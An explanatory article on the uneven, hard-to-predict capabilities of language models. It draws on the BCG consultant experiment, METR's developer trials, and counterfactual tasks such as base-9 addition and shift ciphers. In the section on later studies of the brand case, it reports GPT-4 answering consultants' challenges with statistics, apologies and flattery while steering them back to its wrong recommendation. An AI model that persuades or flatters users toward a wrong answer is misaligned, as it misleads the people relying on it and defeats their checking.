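# The jagged frontier of AI capability and why people misjudge which tasks are alike

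## Why people expect success on one task to carry over to another

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. They do some tasks very well and others badly, even though the tasks can look equally hard to a person. Researchers call the boundary between these tasks the jagged frontier, a phrase from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. The boundary matters to anyone who has seen a model do one job well and has to decide whether to give it the next.

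People find both of these questions trivial: whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 100 meters away, and whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away when the car needs washing. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put questions of both kinds to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared the probabilities it gave to "walk" and "drive." It correctly favored walking to the coffee shop. It also favored walking to the car wash, in all six wordings and by odds of about nine to one, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

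Those odds were measured before the model had written anything. When Qwen3.5-27B could write out an answer, it got 78% of the car-wash type of question right. This was still its worst type. It got 100% on questions where the chosen means could not do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a wider gap in a separate test with two fixed options. It chose correctly in 47% of samples on the car-wash type, where the unstated condition is that some object has to be at the destination, and in 100% on each of the four other types. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the car-wash type in that test.

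Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As the distance grew, Qwen3.5-27B's preference for walking declined along nearly the same curve for coffee and the car wash (a correlation of 0.96). The model switched to driving at about 3 kilometers for coffee and 1 kilometer for the car wash. Needing the car at the car wash had some effect, but the answer depended mostly on distance.

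### How a language model is trained

Training starts with predicting text. Engineers collect an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to slightly raise *p*, the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers −log *p*. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly.

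Two more stages turn that into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. Human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as running the code then scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training does not take into account how hard a task is for people. The algorithm makes whatever adjustments lower the prediction error or raise the score, without checking whether a child could do the task or whether tasks that people group together are improving together. Models learn much of how people sort the world from text that people wrote, so their strengths probably bear some relation to ours, but they need not match. Developers can also score mathematics and code automatically, which makes those skills easier to train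 than tact or common sense. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may make models more uneven by pushing them toward specific goals, but they present this as a possibility that has yet to be measured.

### What a track record can support

A person who trusts a model with a new task because it managed the old ones is reasoning from its track record, meaning its observed successes and failures. This reasoning is sound if the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning the same process picked them all, or if it resembles the old ones in the respects that determine success. If neither condition holds, even a long track record provides no evidence about how the model will do on the new task.

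When new tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, a run of successes can be used to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a model fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* tasks without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 tasks without an error and about 0.1% after 3,000.

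All of this holds only if future tasks are drawn in the same way as the past ones. Suppose the 300 tasks were all routine invoices, and a fifth of next month's invoices will be disputed. The record puts no limit on the error rate for disputed invoices, so the overall error rate could in principle be nearly 21%. If the 300 had included 60 disputed invoices, the same one-fifth share, and all 60 had been handled without error, the limit for disputed invoices would be 5%, compared with 1% for all 300 tasks.

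Li and colleagues' data show how success on one task can fail to carry over to a similar one. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated condition, then made a twin of each with a small edit that removes the condition. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp," and the option that people prefer flips. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the 100 scenarios where the condition applied. The rule of three would put its error rate on more scenarios of the same kind below 3%. But on the twins, it chose wrongly 18% of the time because it acted on a condition that was no longer there. Human raters did this in 10% of their judgments, though that figure makes humans look better than they are because the same judgments decided which scenarios stayed in the set. Part of the model's perfect score evidently came from a lean toward the cautious option, which a test can't detect if caution is correct in every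 case.

Failures on one set of tasks can also be a poor guide to performance on others. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but contain an impossibility, such as lighting a lighter 50 meters underwater. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, caught the problem in 54.8% of them. This result does not imply a similar failure rate on everyday requests, or even on those with a hidden catch, because Wu and colleagues kept the items that had tripped up a strong model and rewrote the ones that had not. They describe the set as a way to expose weaknesses and make no claim about how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

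Nobody can sample next year's tasks in advance, so people predict how an AI will do on them from its results on tasks that seem similar. The same record can support opposite predictions, depending on which similarities they consider. Here is an invented record of four tasks, with a fifth to predict.

| Task | Subject | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a lease | Lease | Summarizing | Success |
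| Explain a lease clause | Lease | Explaining | Success |
| Count the commas in a poem | Poem | Counting | Failure |
| Count the commas in a recipe | Recipe | Counting | Failure |
| Count the commas in a lease | Lease | Counting | ? |

The new task shares its subject with the lease tasks, where the model succeeded both times, and its operation with the counting tasks, where it failed both times. The record fits sorting by subject and sorting by operation equally well, and another 300 lease summaries and 300 miscounted recipes would not change that. A task that separates the two features would help, such as summarizing a recipe. If the model does that well, its success evidently does not depend on the subject being leases. Most people would bet on the operation here, based on beliefs about how the model works that are not in the table.

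In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. For a task at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two. In a gap of length 8 the error peaks at 2, and in a gap of length 2 it peaks at 0.5. Users see an average score for the whole line but not where the known points are.

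The average gap also understates the gaps that users meet. If gaps of length 2 and 8 alternate, the average gap is 5. But a task that lands at random on the line falls in a long gap 80% of the time, so the average gap that users meet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. An evaluation that counts every gap once will therefore make the system look better than it is in use. Gans chose the straight line to keep the mathematics simple, but it makes the user's problem easier in one respect by assuming that there is one correct ordering of tasks by similarity. With the car wash and the coffee shop, people get the ordering itself wrong.

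### Why the inference works for people

Schools, employers and licensing bodies routinely use past performance to judge what people can do. A driving test takes under an hour and covers a handful of streets, but passing it allows a person to drive across a continent. This mostly works because human skills tend to carry over to similar tasks.

Human abilities are positively correlated. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across very different mental tests. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, someone who is two standard deviations above average in one will on average be one standard deviation above in the other, better than about 84% of people. An interviewer who learns that a candidate is superb at one thing is therefore right to expect above-average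 ability at another. But these correlations come from studies of people, who share a kind of brain and a roughly similar upbringing. They do not apply to a language model just because it passed a test written for people.

People also tend to agree about what is hard, so one colleague's struggles are a fair guide to another's. Leading AI models are less alike. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of about 100 software engineering tasks, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42 across tasks, so a firm that knows which jobs suit one of them knows rather little about which suit the other. The two models' scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six.

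People also expect success to carry over because human skills build on one another. Someone who can do long division can subtract, so nobody bothers to check, but one should check with trained networks. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained very small networks on a game in which masses pile up in five slots, and the right prediction depends on the total in slot 1 and what happened in earlier rounds. A person who had learned to total slot 1 could total the others. In the trained networks, a simple statistical method could recover the slot 1 total from the internal state 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5–10% of the time. Only the total needed for the training task was readily available. This is a single-author preprint about toy networks, which are far from language models, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same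 way.

Wu and colleagues found related evidence in full-sized models, which sometimes noticed that a request involved something impossible but carried it out anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of all items. Models could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it without the distracting task. A person who correctly answers "does a lighter work underwater?" would almost certainly not plan a trip around lighting one there, but a correct answer from these models is much weaker evidence that they wouldn't.

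### Moravec's paradox and three separate claims

Researchers noticed decades ago that tasks can be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. As Morris and colleagues summarize the point, high-level reasoning took much less computation than low-level perception. Moravec argued that perception and movement feel easy because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort. How hard a task feels depends on how human brains evolved, so it is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a machine. Language models don't fit his dividing line neatly, since the car-wash question involves no seeing or moving.

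Talk of jaggedness tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

Models are better at some tasks than others. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5.5 solved 100% of one set of logic puzzles, called Snowflake, 54% of a set of very hard sudokus and 26% of a set of mazes, with 50 puzzles in each set. Some of the sudoku failures came from hitting a limit on output length. This unevenness is not very interesting on its own, because people are uneven too. Many good accountants cannot draw, for example.

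A stronger claim is that the unevenness does not follow human difficulty. Morris and colleagues build this into their definition of jaggedness, which is the degree to which a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern, and they propose a numerical index for it. Under that definition, a model whose strengths and weaknesses matched people's would count as smooth, even if its scores varied widely. Testing the claim requires human results on the same tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results for people and models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a trade-press account of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, contrasts models' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad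 with a test of reading analog clocks, where the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. These examples show that large mismatches exist, but because people picked them for being striking, they don't show how well human difficulty predicts model errors across tasks in general.

The remaining claim, that people wrongly predict a model's successes and failures, does not follow from the other two, because users could still learn where even a very alien model succeeds and fails. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) says that one of the failures it describes may soon disappear, but that it is still hard to predict what models fail at and why. That may well be true, but model scores alone cannot establish it. Testing it requires experiments in which people predict what a model will get right and researchers then compare those predictions with the results.

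## The field experiment with Boston Consulting Group consultants

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment in which researchers gave management consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and measured how their work changed. Nobody had to predict what the model would get right. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 made the consultants better and faster at developing a new shoe, but more likely to get a business case wrong. The researchers ran the experiment in May and June 2023 with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global consulting firm, and released a working paper that September. The journal *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026.

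The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from the working paper. It does not appear in the plan that the researchers registered before collecting data, so they had not committed in advance to testing the idea. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, co-author Ethan Mollick uses the term for what AI itself does well and badly. The journal article instead defines a task as inside the frontier if AI assistance improves people's performance and outside it if AI assistance makes their performance worse. The two definitions can classify the same task differently, because a bad answer does little harm if a person ignores it, while a fairly good one may do a lot if the person spends an hour repairing it.

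### Three groups and two assignments

The participants were early-career consultants who made up about 7% of BCG's consultants without management duties. Each first completed a task without AI to provide a baseline. Random assignment then split them into three groups. One group worked without AI. Another used the end-of-April 2023 version of GPT-4 on a company platform that recorded every exchange. The third had the same tool plus videos and documents on how to write prompts for it. Participants had an incentive to do well because their performance could affect their annual bonuses.

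Of the 758 consultants, 385 worked on a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Business students graded each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

The other 373 got the business case, which had one right answer. The head of a fictional clothing company wanted to know which of its three brands, for men, women and children, to invest in to increase revenue. Participants had up to an hour to write a 500- to 750-word recommendation, using a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders.

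Dell'Acqua and colleagues adapted the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews so that the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything a consultant needed. Details in the case's interview notes changed how the numbers should be read and which brand was the right choice. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. The researchers pretested and revised both assignments several times to make sure GPT-4 would do well on the shoe tasks and badly on the case.

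| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, AI users completed 12.2% more tasks on average and took 25.1% less time to reach the last one. Compared with the control group, work scored 29.9% higher for users with only GPT-4 and 33.9% higher for those who also had the overview. Design students with footwear experience later regraded all 18 tasks and found gains of about 36% and 39%. When design students graded only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 11.7% and 14%. Every set of graders found an improvement, but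 its size depended a good deal on what they graded.

Weaker performers seemed to gain the most. Harvard Business School reports that AI users who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31%, while those in the top half improved by 11%. Some of that difference would probably appear without AI, because people who score in the bottom half partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time.

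On the business case, the control group picked the right brand 84.5% of the time. The two AI groups together did so about 65% of the time, a drop of 19 percentage points. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, reported the drop as 23%, which is the same difference as a share of the control group's rate.

Most people who used GPT-4 on the case still got it right. Suppose GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, some users adopted its answer, and the rest matched the control group's accuracy of 84.5%. Then an accuracy of 70.6% implies that about 16% of users adopted the wrong answer (1 − 70.6/84.5), and an accuracy of 60% implies that about 29% did.

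### Wrong answers that read well

BCG consultants and business students also rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. AI users scored higher, even when they had picked the wrong brand. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 out of 10 and correct ones 6.0. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 added 1.4 to 1.8 points to the wrong ones, raising them to about 7, above the unaided correct ones. The estimate is imprecise because only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong.

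This makes it hard for anyone who has only the text, such as a partner reviewing a junior colleague's memo, to judge whether the recommendation is correct. Coherence was a weak sign of correctness even without AI. In the control group, correct memos scored only 0.6 points higher for coherence than wrong ones, and the standard deviation within the group was 2.2 points. If the reviewer does not know who used AI, even that sign seems to disappear. Combining the published estimates for all three groups gives an average of roughly 6.6 for both correct and wrong recommendations, so the reviewer would have to go back to the interview notes to tell them apart.

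### What one business case can support

In a 2023 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that finding a task GPT-4 would fail "wasn't easy," and that the team settled on a problem that used the AI's blind spots to make it give a wrong but convincing answer.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could make skilled professionals worse at work close to their daily jobs, but not how often that happened. If the researchers searched for one task that GPT-4 would get wrong, such tasks might be one in three or one in a thousand. The 18 shoe tasks also cannot show how often GPT-4 helps, because the researchers picked them knowing that GPT-4 did them well. A firm cannot average the two results to find out whether AI is worth using, because the researchers chose the mix of tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the use of a single task outside the frontier an inherent limitation.

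The claim that the two assignments were similarly difficult for people also rests on the designers' judgment. They aimed for comparable complexity, and 11 senior BCG partners confirmed that the tasks drew on skills that matter in the job. But different people did the two assignments, and graders scored them on different scales, so the data can't show that consultants found them equally hard. The article's drawing of the frontier is a sketch made with ChatGPT and doesn't plot any measurements.

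Consultants given GPT-4 and a prompting overview did 10.6 points worse on the case than those given GPT-4 alone. The overview covered GPT-4's limitations as well as how to prompt it, and BCG suggested that the training may have made people overconfident. That is possible, but the gap could also be due to chance. If the overview made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur 8–10% of the time, depending on what else the analysis adjusts for, which does not meet the usual 5% standard. The evidence that having GPT-4 did harm is much stronger. If GPT-4 made no difference, a drop as large as the one in the group without the overview would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The overview clearly did not remove this harm, whether or not it added to it.

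The experiment also provides a small test of how well people's success on one task predicts their success on a similar one. Before the brand case, all participants worked without AI on a similar case about which of the same company's sales channels to develop. Those who got it right were only about 11 percentage points more likely to get the brand case right, after adjusting for which group they were in. Two-thirds of participants had GPT-4 for the brand case, which may have weakened the link. Still, success on the first case was limited evidence of success on the second, even with the same person, company and format.

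### Misjudged similarity or over-reliance

A consultant could have accepted GPT-4's wrong answer because she believed the case was like other work GPT-4 had handled well. She could also have accepted it without any particular view about the case, because it saved effort or read convincingly. Only the first reason involves a mistake about which tasks are alike. Accepting answers to save effort would do harm wherever the model was wrong, whether or not its abilities were jagged.

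The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Nobody asked the consultants whether they expected GPT-4 to solve the case. Each consultant did only one of the assignments, so those working on the case had not seen GPT-4 succeed at the shoe assignment first. Any track record they relied on came from their own earlier use of AI tools, which varied from person to person.

Harvard Business School attributes the failure to over-reliance on AI output, not to ignorance of the task. Consultants evidently could solve the case, since the control group got it right 84.5% of the time. AI users also spent 18% to 30% less time on it, and the group that saved the most time was the least accurate, which suggests that some of them read the interviews less carefully. But a consultant who wrongly believed that GPT-4 could handle the case would also have skipped the reading, so the time saved is consistent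 with either over-reliance or a mistaken belief about GPT-4's ability. A better test would show some consultants how GPT-4 did on a similar task, then ask all of them to predict its answer to the case before seeing it. Other researchers have since measured such beliefs directly.

Later studies of the same brand case suggest that some people did question what they were given. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports on 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its recommendation. If they kept pushing, it produced apologies and flattery, then a wider range of arguments, but kept steering them toward its original conclusion.

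These consultants did check the answer, but with the same system that had made the mistake. A colleague who had overlooked something in the interviews would often find it when asked to look again. Anyone who expected the same from GPT-4 was still reasoning from people to a model, though the task they misjudged was now checking an answer rather than choosing a brand. Over-reliance may therefore come partly from misjudging which tasks are alike. It is unclear from Walsh's account how many of the 72 expected this.

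MIT Sloan describes a related analysis of how 244 consultants, the number who had GPT-4 in the experiment, worked on the case. The researchers sorted them into "self-automators," who left most of the work to GPT-4, "cyborgs," who went back and forth with it continuously, and "centaurs," who tightly controlled how they used it, guided by their own expertise. According to Fortune (2026), the consultants who kept control of the analysis were not misled, while cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its work sometimes became convinced of a wrong answer. But the consultants chose these styles themselves, so those who kept control may have already been better at business cases. If so, telling others to work the same way would help less than the comparison suggests.

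### Later models and a second BCG experiment

The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model may well account for what the interviews imply. No one seems to have published a test of a newer model on this case or a rerun of the whole experiment with one. The follow-ups about persuasion and working styles also concern GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier.

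Even if a current model solved the case, a consulting firm would learn fairly little from that. The researchers built the case around the blind spots of one model, so a correct answer from another would show only that this particular case doesn't mislead it. To find out whether a newer model has blind spots of its own, someone would have to repeat the pretesting with that model and see how hard it is to find a case that consultants can solve and it can't.

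Broader tests of professional work are only loosely comparable to the BCG experiment. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) presents 200 test cases in investment banking, management consulting, law and medicine, with scoring rubrics written by experts. GPT-5 scored highest of the 23 models, averaging 64.2% across the four fields, though stronger models have come out since. APEX tested models working alone, whereas the BCG experiment measured people who could overrule the model.

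In a second BCG experiment, from 2024, some generalist consultants were randomly given GPT-4 and training in using it for data science, while others were trained to use ordinary resources such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. GPT-4 could not fully automate any of the tasks. BCG reports that on one of them, writing code to clean up data, consultants with AI reached 86% of the benchmark set by professional data scientists, 49 points better than those without it. A model's failure to complete a task alone is therefore not enough to put the task outside the frontier, if "outside" means that using AI makes people perform worse.

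### METR's trial with software developers

In a randomized trial with programmers, researchers did ask participants what they expected. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The developers submitted 246 real tasks from large open-source software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI.

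Before each draw, the developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On average they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the study, they still estimated that AI had saved them 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, these figures mean they would expect to need 91 minutes with it, take 143, and later estimate that they had taken 96. Outside experts given a description of the study also predicted savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

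These tasks came from the developers' own to-do lists, whereas the BCG case was chosen to defeat the AI. The trial is therefore better evidence about ordinary work, though only for a few highly experienced people on projects that average over a million lines of code and have strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not mean AI was useless in other settings.

Earlier experiments had found large gains in programming, and the forecasters seem to have expected that success to carry over to similar tasks. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers with AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster. The researchers note that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of what the models saw in training. Writing a small web server and fixing a mature project are both "programming," but the speed-up on the first was poor evidence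 about the second. Whether the developers reasoned this way is unknown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

A more basic problem is that people can misjudge their own track record with AI, which they need to know before they can reason from it. After the study, the developers estimated that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. A consultant who picks the wrong brand can be told so afterward, but a developer who spends an hour on a task that would have taken 50 minutes without AI has no visible error to notice.

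METR's more recent data no longer show a slowdown. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for 10 developers from the original trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but it calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join a study that barred AI from half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks where AI was barred. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

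In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value AI adds to their work. This avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but it relies on their own estimates, and in 2025 the developers estimated that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The developers who held back tasks were sorting their work by what they thought AI could do. One told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. If developers have learned to sort well, they understand the frontier better than they did in early 2025. METR can't check whether they have, because the held-back tasks never entered the experiment.

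## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

The BCG researchers had to search for a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, and they relied on judgment in rating it about as hard as the shoe assignment. Arithmetic, chess and simple ciphers allow a closer comparison. Researchers can take a task that a model does well, change one of its rules and keep the procedure the same. A person who can do the original can also do the new version, though perhaps more slowly. If a model can't, its success on the original probably came from something narrower than knowing the procedure.

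Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks this way. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who wrote the requests about lighters underwater.) They treat a task as a function that turns an input into an answer under a set of conditions. Adding 27 and 35, for example, gives 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9. The usual conditions are the default, and a version with one default rule changed is a counterfactual variant. A variant only has to be less common than the default in the text that models learn from, so it can still be something people use, such as base 8 or 16 in programming or a retuned guitar.

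### Addition in base 9

In base 10, the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and there is no digit 9, so counting runs 7, 8, 10, 11. To add 27 and 35 in base 10, we first add 7 + 5 to get twelve, which is one ten and two left over. We write 2, carry 1, and add 2 + 3 + 1 to get 6, so the answer is 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63. We can check this in base 10, where the base-9 number 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 35 is 32, and their sum, 57, is 6 × 9 + 3.

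Some sums, such as 21 + 34 = 55, come out the same in base 9 and base 10 because nothing carries. A model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would still get these right, so Wu and colleagues left them out. They gave four models from early 2023 a thousand two-digit sums in each base. Told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0% to 9.8%, and an early version of Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%.

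A model could also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question that still depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, 20 follows 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9. Half of the questions required a carry, so even if all its errors fell in that half, it handled a carry correctly 80% of the time. At that rate, it would get a sum with two carries right about 64% of the time, far above its actual 38.6%. GPT-4's trouble with the rule itself therefore probably explains only part of the drop. Claude passed only 47.5% of the checks, which makes its near-zero score harder to interpret.

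Accuracy also depended on how common a base is. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 than bases 8 and 16 are, but programmers use 8 and 16 much more. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. In base 8, its score rose to 82.3% when it didn't write out the steps. A person who knew the procedure would be unlikely to do worse by writing it out. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorized answers without learning how to derive them, though they also consider that telling it to think step by step may make it overcomplicate an easy task.

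With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, so it could do most of these sums when shown how. But its skill in base 10 carried over less easily than a person's would, since someone who can already add in base 10 needs little more than an explanation of the digits.

### Chess, code and retuned guitars

The other tasks follow the same plan. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy under the usual rule, under one changed rule, and on the comprehension check. GPT-4 worked step by step on every task except writing programs.

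| Task | Changed rule | Usual | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Write a program | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | None of its own |
| Find the main subject and verb | Verb first, then object, then subject | 76.0% | 70.0% | 99.0% |
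| Draw a logical conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Place objects in a room | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Draw an object with code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Finger a guitar chord | Two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Name a note in a famous tune | A key other than C major | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
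| Complete a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

For the programming tasks, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that positions in a list or a piece of text start at 1 instead of 0. Position 4 in "qrstu" is therefore "t", whereas in Python it is "u". GPT-4 got over 90% of such simple lookups right, but only about a quarter of the full programs.

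The test used 400 four-move chess openings. Half were legal only on a normal board and half only on the altered one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 53.6% on the altered board, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with that many openings, even though it always correctly identified where the knights and bishops started.

The room task shows most clearly that a model can state a rule without applying it. The prompt described a room with an object on each of three sides and gave the coordinates of north, south, east and west. GPT-4 had to list the four directions and place the objects in the same answer. With the compass turned around, it listed the directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 rooms out of 100, fewer than the 17 or so expected from guessing. GPT-4 was the most accurate model with the usual compass but the least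 accurate with the turned one, while Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%.

That reversal was an exception. Models that did better under the usual rule generally did better under the changed one too, and the chords and card puzzles that were harder for GPT-4 under one rule were also harder under the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that ordinary test scores are still useful. Results on the familiar version therefore help predict which of two models will do better on the variant, but they are little help in predicting how well either will do. Accuracies between 98% and 100% under the usual rule fell to anywhere from 9% to 83% under a changed one.

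The variants are not all equally fair. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, and that a musician might recall a tune in its usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Other variants can be too easy. Their logic puzzles replaced familiar words with absurd ones, so a model could swap the words back and solve the original, which may be why GPT-4 held up relatively well on them.

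### Shift ciphers and how often a task appears in text

If models do better on the usual rule because they have seen more of it, then they should also tend to do better on tasks that appear more often in text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the ones before it, and they argue that it leaves traces in everything a language model does.

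One of their tasks is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Decoding a message with a shift of 13 means subtracting 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet, and adding 26 if the result is below 1. In FGNL, F is 6, and 6 − 13 + 26 = 19, which is S. G (7) becomes 20 (T), N (14) becomes 1 (A), and L (12) becomes 25 (Y), so the word is STAY.

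With a shift of 2, STAY becomes UVCA. Decoding subtracts 2 from each letter's position, so U, the 21st letter, becomes the 19th, S. V becomes T, C becomes A, and A wraps around to Y. For a person, this is the same work as decoding a shift of 13, and perhaps a little quicker because two letters are easy to count back. But online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so it appears about 60 times as often in internet text as a shift of 2.

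McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. Each prompt named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with each of the other 22. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in text. A shift of 1 is the natural first example of a cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded only 2% of the messages with a shift of 2, though someone who had seen it decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have expected it to manage 2 as well.

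GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent English. When given a message encoded with a shift of 12 about something that was not exactly planned, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." As with the wrong memos in the BCG experiment, a reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect it. GPT-4 reads tokens instead of letters, but it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so the mistakes were not simply due to an inability to spell.

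Other pairs gave similar results. GPT-4 got 76% right when it had to join the first letters of a list of words, and 3% when it had to join the second letters. It got 33% right when it had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none right when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in C4, a large collection of web pages McCoy and colleagues used for their counts.

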